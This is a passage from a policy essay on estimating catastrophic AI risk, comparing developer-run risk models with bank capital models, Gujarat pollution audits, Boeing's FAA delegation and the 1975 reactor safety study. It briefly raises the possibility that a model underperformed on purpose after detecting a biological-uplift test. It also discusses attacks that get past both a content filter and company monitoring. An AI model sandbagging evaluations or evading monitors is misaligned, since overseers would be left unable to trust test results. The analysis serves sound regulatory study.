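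Whoever builds the risk model still has a good deal of power over the estimate. Murray and colleagues list attackers, targets and methods that combine into 560 possible scenarios. They modelled nine, chosen partly because similar attacks had happened before. Leaving a scenario out of the calculation treats its risk as zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice favours familiar crimes over new ones and that their method does not yet produce a total risk to compare with a limit. The method also probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, which matter most in a law about catastrophes.

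### An example in dollars

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this approach to look for minimum thresholds that all developers could share. Their cyber example starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausibly $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this baseline among ten kinds of attack. For password theft through fake messages, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per successful attempt, which comes to $80 billion a year.

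Next they estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They assume that it would increase the number of attacks and, for all but the most skilled attackers, the chance of success, but not the damage from each successful attack. The estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year. To keep it below $1 billion, a developer would have to restrict access so tightly that only about 1.5% of that harm still occurred.

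The main assumptions are easy to vary, because the dollar figures rise and fall in proportion to the baseline:

| Assumption | Added harm per year, public access | Share that could get through under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| Defenders' AI cancels all the added low-skill crime | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |

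Public release fails in every row. It is much less clear whether a release to vetted customers would pass. The safeguards would have to let through less than some threshold between 0.7% and 7.4%, and no public data show what share real safeguards let through. A panel using this calculation could say fairly firmly that public release fails, but it should decline to judge a release to vetted customers until somebody has audited the safeguards.

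That firmness depends on the inputs, most of which Anterola and colleagues chose to illustrate the method. They adjusted the ten kinds of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. The $1 billion limit is also a poor fit, because California's law applies it to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion would come from many small crimes. At that rate, AI-assisted crime would pass the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe in about eighteen months without any event that most people would call a catastrophe.

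The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete The Last Ones, the UK institute's earlier practice network, often enough to rule out a fluke. The number of attempts and the computing budget would be fixed in advance. Two models released in April 2026 completed the network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, the weaker model. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, although Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos anyway. A shared threshold would have covered both models. By December it would probably apply to most new frontier models, so regulators would need the higher thresholds that the paper also sketches, for finding unknown flaws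 and for breaking into hardened targets.

### Where a shared model runs out of data

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a usable threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can check a cybercrime model against victim surveys and breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record, so the number of attempts, the chance of success and the death toll are all conjecture. AI models already help greatly with the knowledge an attacker would need, but physical obstacles and a lack of hands-on skill still hold most people back, and no standard test covers the whole process.

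The nearest substitute is Anthropic's own trials, which compare how well people plan with and without a model's help. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so this difference could be noise, and Opus 4.6 might also have underperformed if it detected the test. Anterola and colleagues specify what a future threshold should measure but decline to set one.

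For AI that speeds up AI research, the thresholds measure the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's is double the earlier rate for a year. If "several" means three, both amount to twelve extra months of progress, gained over three months under OpenAI's threshold and over a year under Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold version as the shared minimum. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times its earlier trend. That is well short of the proposed shared threshold, but it would have passed Anthropic's own if it had continued for a year and AI had been the cause.

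A minimum that every company can accept tends to be close to the most permissive company's position. A panel that wanted a stricter threshold would have to justify it on grounds other than the companies' agreement, and no government has yet given a panel the authority to impose one.

The field is also young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, says the field rests on only a small number of publications and describes two main approaches, one of which is the six-step method. A regulator could still use it now by dividing the work. A panel could publish ranges once or twice a year for inputs that change slowly, such as the number of attackers and the damage from a successful attack. For each new model, a testing institute would measure its abilities and safeguards and put the results into the same calculation. The panel would then have fixed much of the admissible range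 before anyone knew which company would benefit.

### The objection that the numbers are baseless

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on figures like these when they estimate the risk of human extinction. They say insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small ones. They call probabilities of AI extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have neither a record nor a theory to base them on.

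A forecaster's track record on ordinary events shows almost nothing about their skill at judging rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better. Pooling forecasts does not solve the problem either, because the forecasters may share the same bias.

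They also argue that legitimacy requires a state to give people reasons they could accept when it restricts their freedom, and that a risk estimate nobody can explain is not such a reason. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they see no need to restrict AI development.

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's other claim, that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Another reply is that people who avoid numbers still rely on probabilities but express them in vague words. METR and Anthropic could agree that a risk was "very low" without either learning what the other meant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers can be just as confusing. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance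 of AI doom at only 15%.

The objection applies with nearly full force to estimates of extinction and loss of control, and Anterola and colleagues concede something close to it for biological weapons. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where a forecast that losses will rise tenfold can prove wrong within a year or two. It barely applies to a threshold based on completing a practice network, because that threshold measures something a model has done.

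A regulator's position also differs from the one the essay describes. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more justification from those who cite high estimates, because those people want to restrict others. But a developer that releases a model is relying on a low estimate, and it exposes people to a risk they have not agreed to. If such probabilities are baseless, the developer's 1 in 100,000 is as baseless as the outsider's 1 in 1,000. If the regulator rejected both figures, the law's default rule would determine whether the model could be released.

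## How other industries decided who calculates the risk

Regulators of banks, factories, aircraft and nuclear reactors have had to decide how far to trust a company's estimate of the risk it creates. Large banks use their own models to calculate their risk. Factories in Gujarat, India, hired their own pollution auditors, and Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the US government. The government itself commissioned the first full estimate of the risk from nuclear reactors. Outsiders later found serious faults in all four arrangements, and in banking and pollution control they could measure the errors.

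### Banks that used their own models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it because capital is an expensive way to fund a loan. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agrees on the minimum. Its first rules, from 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups with a fixed requirement for each. Two loans in the same group needed the same capital even if one was much riskier, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskier one.

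The next version, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and the lower its estimate, the less capital it needed. Supervisors had to approve every model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The bank also had to check its estimates against actual defaults every year.

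Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the estimates against the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 used their own models. These were the largest banks, and they moved their loans to the new system in stages as supervisors approved each model. Between 2008 and 2012 they therefore had two kinds of loan. They estimated the chance of default for both, but the estimate affected how much capital they needed for only one kind.

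| Loans at the 45 banks | Average estimated chance of default | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected the capital requirement | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate had no effect on it | 2.6% | 2.2% |

On average, the banks were too optimistic only where optimism saved them money.

The two kinds of loan might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also compared the default risks that two of these banks estimated for the same company when it borrowed from both in the same year. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22–29% lower than those that did not. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risks for the same company than banks with plenty. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

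The error was largest for the loans the banks considered safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks expected about 0.06% to default and 0.53% did, roughly nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were 1.2 times the estimate. Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts accidental underestimates in the lowest quarter. Honest mistakes alone should also have made the highest estimates too high, but they were slightly too low.

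The banks seem to have known more than they reported. They charged more interest on the loans they described as safer (8.8% on average) than on the others (7.9%). Supervisors didn't see the interest rates, and they examined hundreds of models one at a time, with few defaults to learn from in each. The bias was mostly in new lending. The banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new system, where a change might have been noticed.

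Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. A more innocent explanation they discuss is that the bank with the most optimistic model of a company may offer it the best terms and win the loan, so optimistic mistakes accumulate in the register. The interest rates make this unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers also can't tell whether the supervisors were naive or captured by the banks.

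Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own model. Under the "output floor" in the final Basel III package of 2017, a bank must hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard rules would require. If the standard rules require €100 million and the bank's model produces a figure of €50 million, the bank has to hold €72.5 million. The European Central Bank also began reviewing banks' models in 2017, with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. The review had nearly three times as many people as the EU's AI Office had for enforcement in the summer of 2026.

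American regulators proposed to go further in March 2026. Mondaq reports that their plan would stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, but it also rejects the output floor for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets. Banks could still use their own models for market risk if supervisors approved, which would depend on how well the models worked at each trading desk (Simpson Thacher, 2026).

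A floor for AI would need a standard calculation to compare the developer's estimate with, perhaps one of the shared risk models from the previous section. Suppose that calculation put the yearly risk from an AI model at 1 in 2,000, while the developer's own estimate was 1 in 100,000. With a 72.5% floor, the developer could claim a risk no lower than about 1 in 2,800, and the model would fail the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000. With a 10% floor, the developer could claim 1 in 20,000 and release the model. Whoever chose the floor would therefore have a large influence on which models were released.

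A strict floor would also give developers less reason to build exceptionally good safeguards, because they couldn't get full credit for them, much as the 1988 rules gave banks little reason to prefer the safer loan. The 72.5% figure suits banking, where the standard rules and the banks' models usually differ by a factor of two or so, but estimates of catastrophic risk from AI can differ by a factor of a hundred.

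The German evidence also gives reason not to rely on official approval of a developer's method, because every biased model had passed a supervisor's review. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to those too. It may work better to compare a company's official estimate with the figures it uses for its own decisions, as the researchers did with interest rates. METR did something similar when it compared Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. A regulator could also ask what a developer tells its insurers.

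### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor, as developers probably would under the FRONTIER Act. The safeguards were good on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

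Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but visiting a typical textile factory three times and analysing the samples cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the factories into the new system for two years and left the rest in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

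- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked factories in the old system, which the auditors there had not expected. Those auditors had falsely reported compliance with the pollution standard in 29% of readings. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, they reported 7% of the factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

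Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, puts the drop at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings that met the standard did not clearly increase.

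The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen, and repeating them would do less good if auditors could still win customers by being known as lenient.

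Gujarat began assigning environmental auditors at random in 2015, using software so that officials can't influence the choice. India's national audit rules of 2025 also require random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

Congress or a state could copy much of this for AI. The government could collect a fee from each developer, assign the verifier and pay it, so that the verifier would not lose a customer by writing a harsh report. This would require no new science. But Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, and AI might have only three verifiers. Two reports a year on each of six developers would make twelve, so repeating 20% of them would mean checking two or three. The government would have to repeat a much larger share to catch a careless verifier.

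Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney with the same instruments should get nearly the same reading, but two honest AI verifiers might put a model's risk at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the government assigned one of them at random, chance would decide whether the model passed. It could assign both, but it would then need a rule for combining their estimates. It also couldn't pay a bonus for accuracy, because nobody knows the true risk. A bonus for agreeing with the other verifier would reward both for giving the most common answer.

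Repeated checks would work better for the measurements behind an estimate. A second team could rerun a sample of the capability tests, or try again to get past the safeguards, and compare results. Auditors could then no longer safely invent or skip tests, which was the main abuse in Gujarat, but they could still be too optimistic about what the results meant.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

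The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Regulators set the risk limit for aircraft makers, while AI developers set their own. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and accept higher rates for less serious failures.

The FAA shares the checking with some of the manufacturer's own employees, whom it authorises to examine designs and approve test results on its behalf. These people know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need many more engineers to replace them. But the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

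Boeing's 737 MAX went into service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA later required it to use two, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

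US accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing had mistakenly assumed that the crew would recognise the problem and correct it. Under federal guidelines, pilots are assumed to respond to such a condition within four seconds, Business Jet Traveler reports, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. A "catastrophic" rating would have made it very hard to justify a design that depended on one sensor.

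Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's preliminary report, quoted by Good Morning America, concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns internally about MCAS, including the danger of repeated activation. According to Business Jet Traveler, the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

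In March 2020 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) said that these employees had an inherent conflict of interest and that production pressure had endangered safety. Its final report, in September, drew on about 600,000 pages of documents. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA (Fortune, 2020).

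Delegation explains only part of what went wrong, because the FAA also failed to act in time on its own high estimate of the risk. After the first crash, the agency calculated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, a figure that became public at a House hearing in December 2019. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it instead warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

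Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but tightened it:

- The FAA must approve each new employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf.
- The manufacturer's managers may not interfere with these employees' work for the FAA.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
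- The FAA must check the assumptions about how people will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

A company that decides whether its own change is minor can escape scrutiny without hiding any test results, and this seems directly relevant to AI. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer skip outside testing of a model that it judges "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Boeing made a similar argument about the MAX, which it presented as a new version of a familiar aircraft. An official should therefore decide whether a change is minor, or at least review the company's decision.

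Second, an expert inside the company protects the public only if their warnings reach somebody with the power to act. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would work for the government in developers' offices, so they would have less reason to stay silent than Boeing's employees did. An AI law that relied on developers' own staff would need at least the protections that Congress added in 2020, including a way to contact the regulator directly.

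The comparison with aviation is weaker after release. Airliners carry flight recorders, investigators usually find the cause of a crash, and the corrected design then flies for decades. A developer may replace an AI model before anyone works out what went wrong with it.

### A government estimate that was too sure of itself

In all three cases so far, the company or someone it paid produced a biased estimate. The first thorough estimate of the risk from nuclear reactors came instead from the government. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead the study. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer, a commission adviser, liked the plan but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet.

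Commercial reactors had not had a meltdown, so Rasmussen's team calculated the chance of one from smaller failures. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Operators have records of how often pumps and valves fail. The team multiplied the chances along each path to disaster and added up the results.

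The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission had taken over the regulation of reactors that January. The government's regulatory staff had already reviewed the work. Muntzing reported in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that they substantially agreed that the risk was very low but found the study optimistic about some of the consequences of an accident.

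Outside critics were much harsher, and in 1977 the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. The group's seven members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety and spent a year on the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and called the study an honest effort. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in them.

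They gave several reasons, including thin data and poor statistics. One of the most important was common-cause failure. Suppose a reactor has two pumps and each fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the true figure is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The study also had errors that overstated the risk. For example, it left out operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

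Lewis and colleagues also called the study inscrutable, because a reader could hardly follow any calculation from start to finish, and judged its peer review inadequate. The executive summary, which was all that most politicians and journalists read, did not make the uncertainty clear enough, and people misused it to argue that the risk from reactors was acceptable.

The industry disagreed about the size of the problem. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the power companies' research institute, argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

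The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sided with Lewis. In January 1979, its chairman sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). In a passage quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. According to a history on the commission's website, it also told its staff to be careful with the method, and one official remembered this instruction as having "a chilling effect".

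Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was not giving these findings enough weight in its research and rules. Rasmussen's study was more useful for identifying sources of risk than for its headline risk estimate.

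Regulators then returned to estimating accident probabilities. In the United States, nuclear plant operators now calculate these probabilities for their own plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the calculations they use to support requests for licence changes. The operator knows the plant, and the regulator can compare its figures with those from other plants and with industry records of component failures.

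The study is a reason not to assume that an estimate of AI risk is reliable just because a government produced it. Rasmussen's sponsor wanted nuclear power to succeed, just as the departments that house CAISI and the UK institute want their countries' AI industries to grow. The official review before Lewis's largely agreed with the study. Lewis and colleagues, who found most of the study's faults, were independent of the people who produced it, and they recorded that the commissioners had never tried to influence them. But their report appeared almost three years after the study, which would be far too slow for AI.

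Common-cause failure also applies to AI safeguards. In the invented example from the first section, the developer estimated that 2% of attempts would get past its safeguards. Suppose it multiplied a 10% chance of getting past a filter by a 20% chance of then escaping the company's monitoring. If every trick that gets past the filter also escapes the monitoring, perhaps because both use the same underlying model, the right figure is 10%, which was the outsider's estimate. The developer and the outsider could have reached their different estimates from identical test results.

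The comparison is weaker for deliberate attacks. Unlike a faulty valve, attackers can look for the weakest point and choose the moment when a failure would do the most damage. They also share what they find, so a failure rate measured a month before release may be too low by the time the model is on sale.

### How long a record would take

The German banks' bias was easy to detect once somebody had the data. A bank that puts the average risk of default at 1.8% expects 36 defaults among 2,000 loans. If the true risk is 2.6%, it will have about 52. If the defaults were independent, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. One large bank could collect this evidence in a year.

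To reject the outsider's estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year as too high with 95% confidence, an AI regulator would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, even if all models carried the same risk. With 50 frontier models in use, that would take 60 years. Confirming in the same way that the risk is no higher than the developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would take 6,000 years. A single catastrophe would be strong evidence against the lower estimate, but regulation is meant to prevent one.

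Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of rare disasters from data on common failures. AI assessors can use similar data for some of their inputs, such as how often people try to misuse a model and how many get past the safeguards. Where there is too little data to do this, Lewis and colleagues advised assessors to state the limits of their knowledge and give only upper or lower bounds. Assessors should not be pressured, they advised, to put a figure on something that nobody can quantify.

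A good record on common events would not prove that a developer's estimates of rare ones were sound, either. The German banks came within 20% of the truth on the loans they considered riskiest, but were wrong by a factor of nine on those they considered safest. Every estimate that a developer offers in support of a release is like the latter, because it concerns a risk the developer considers low.
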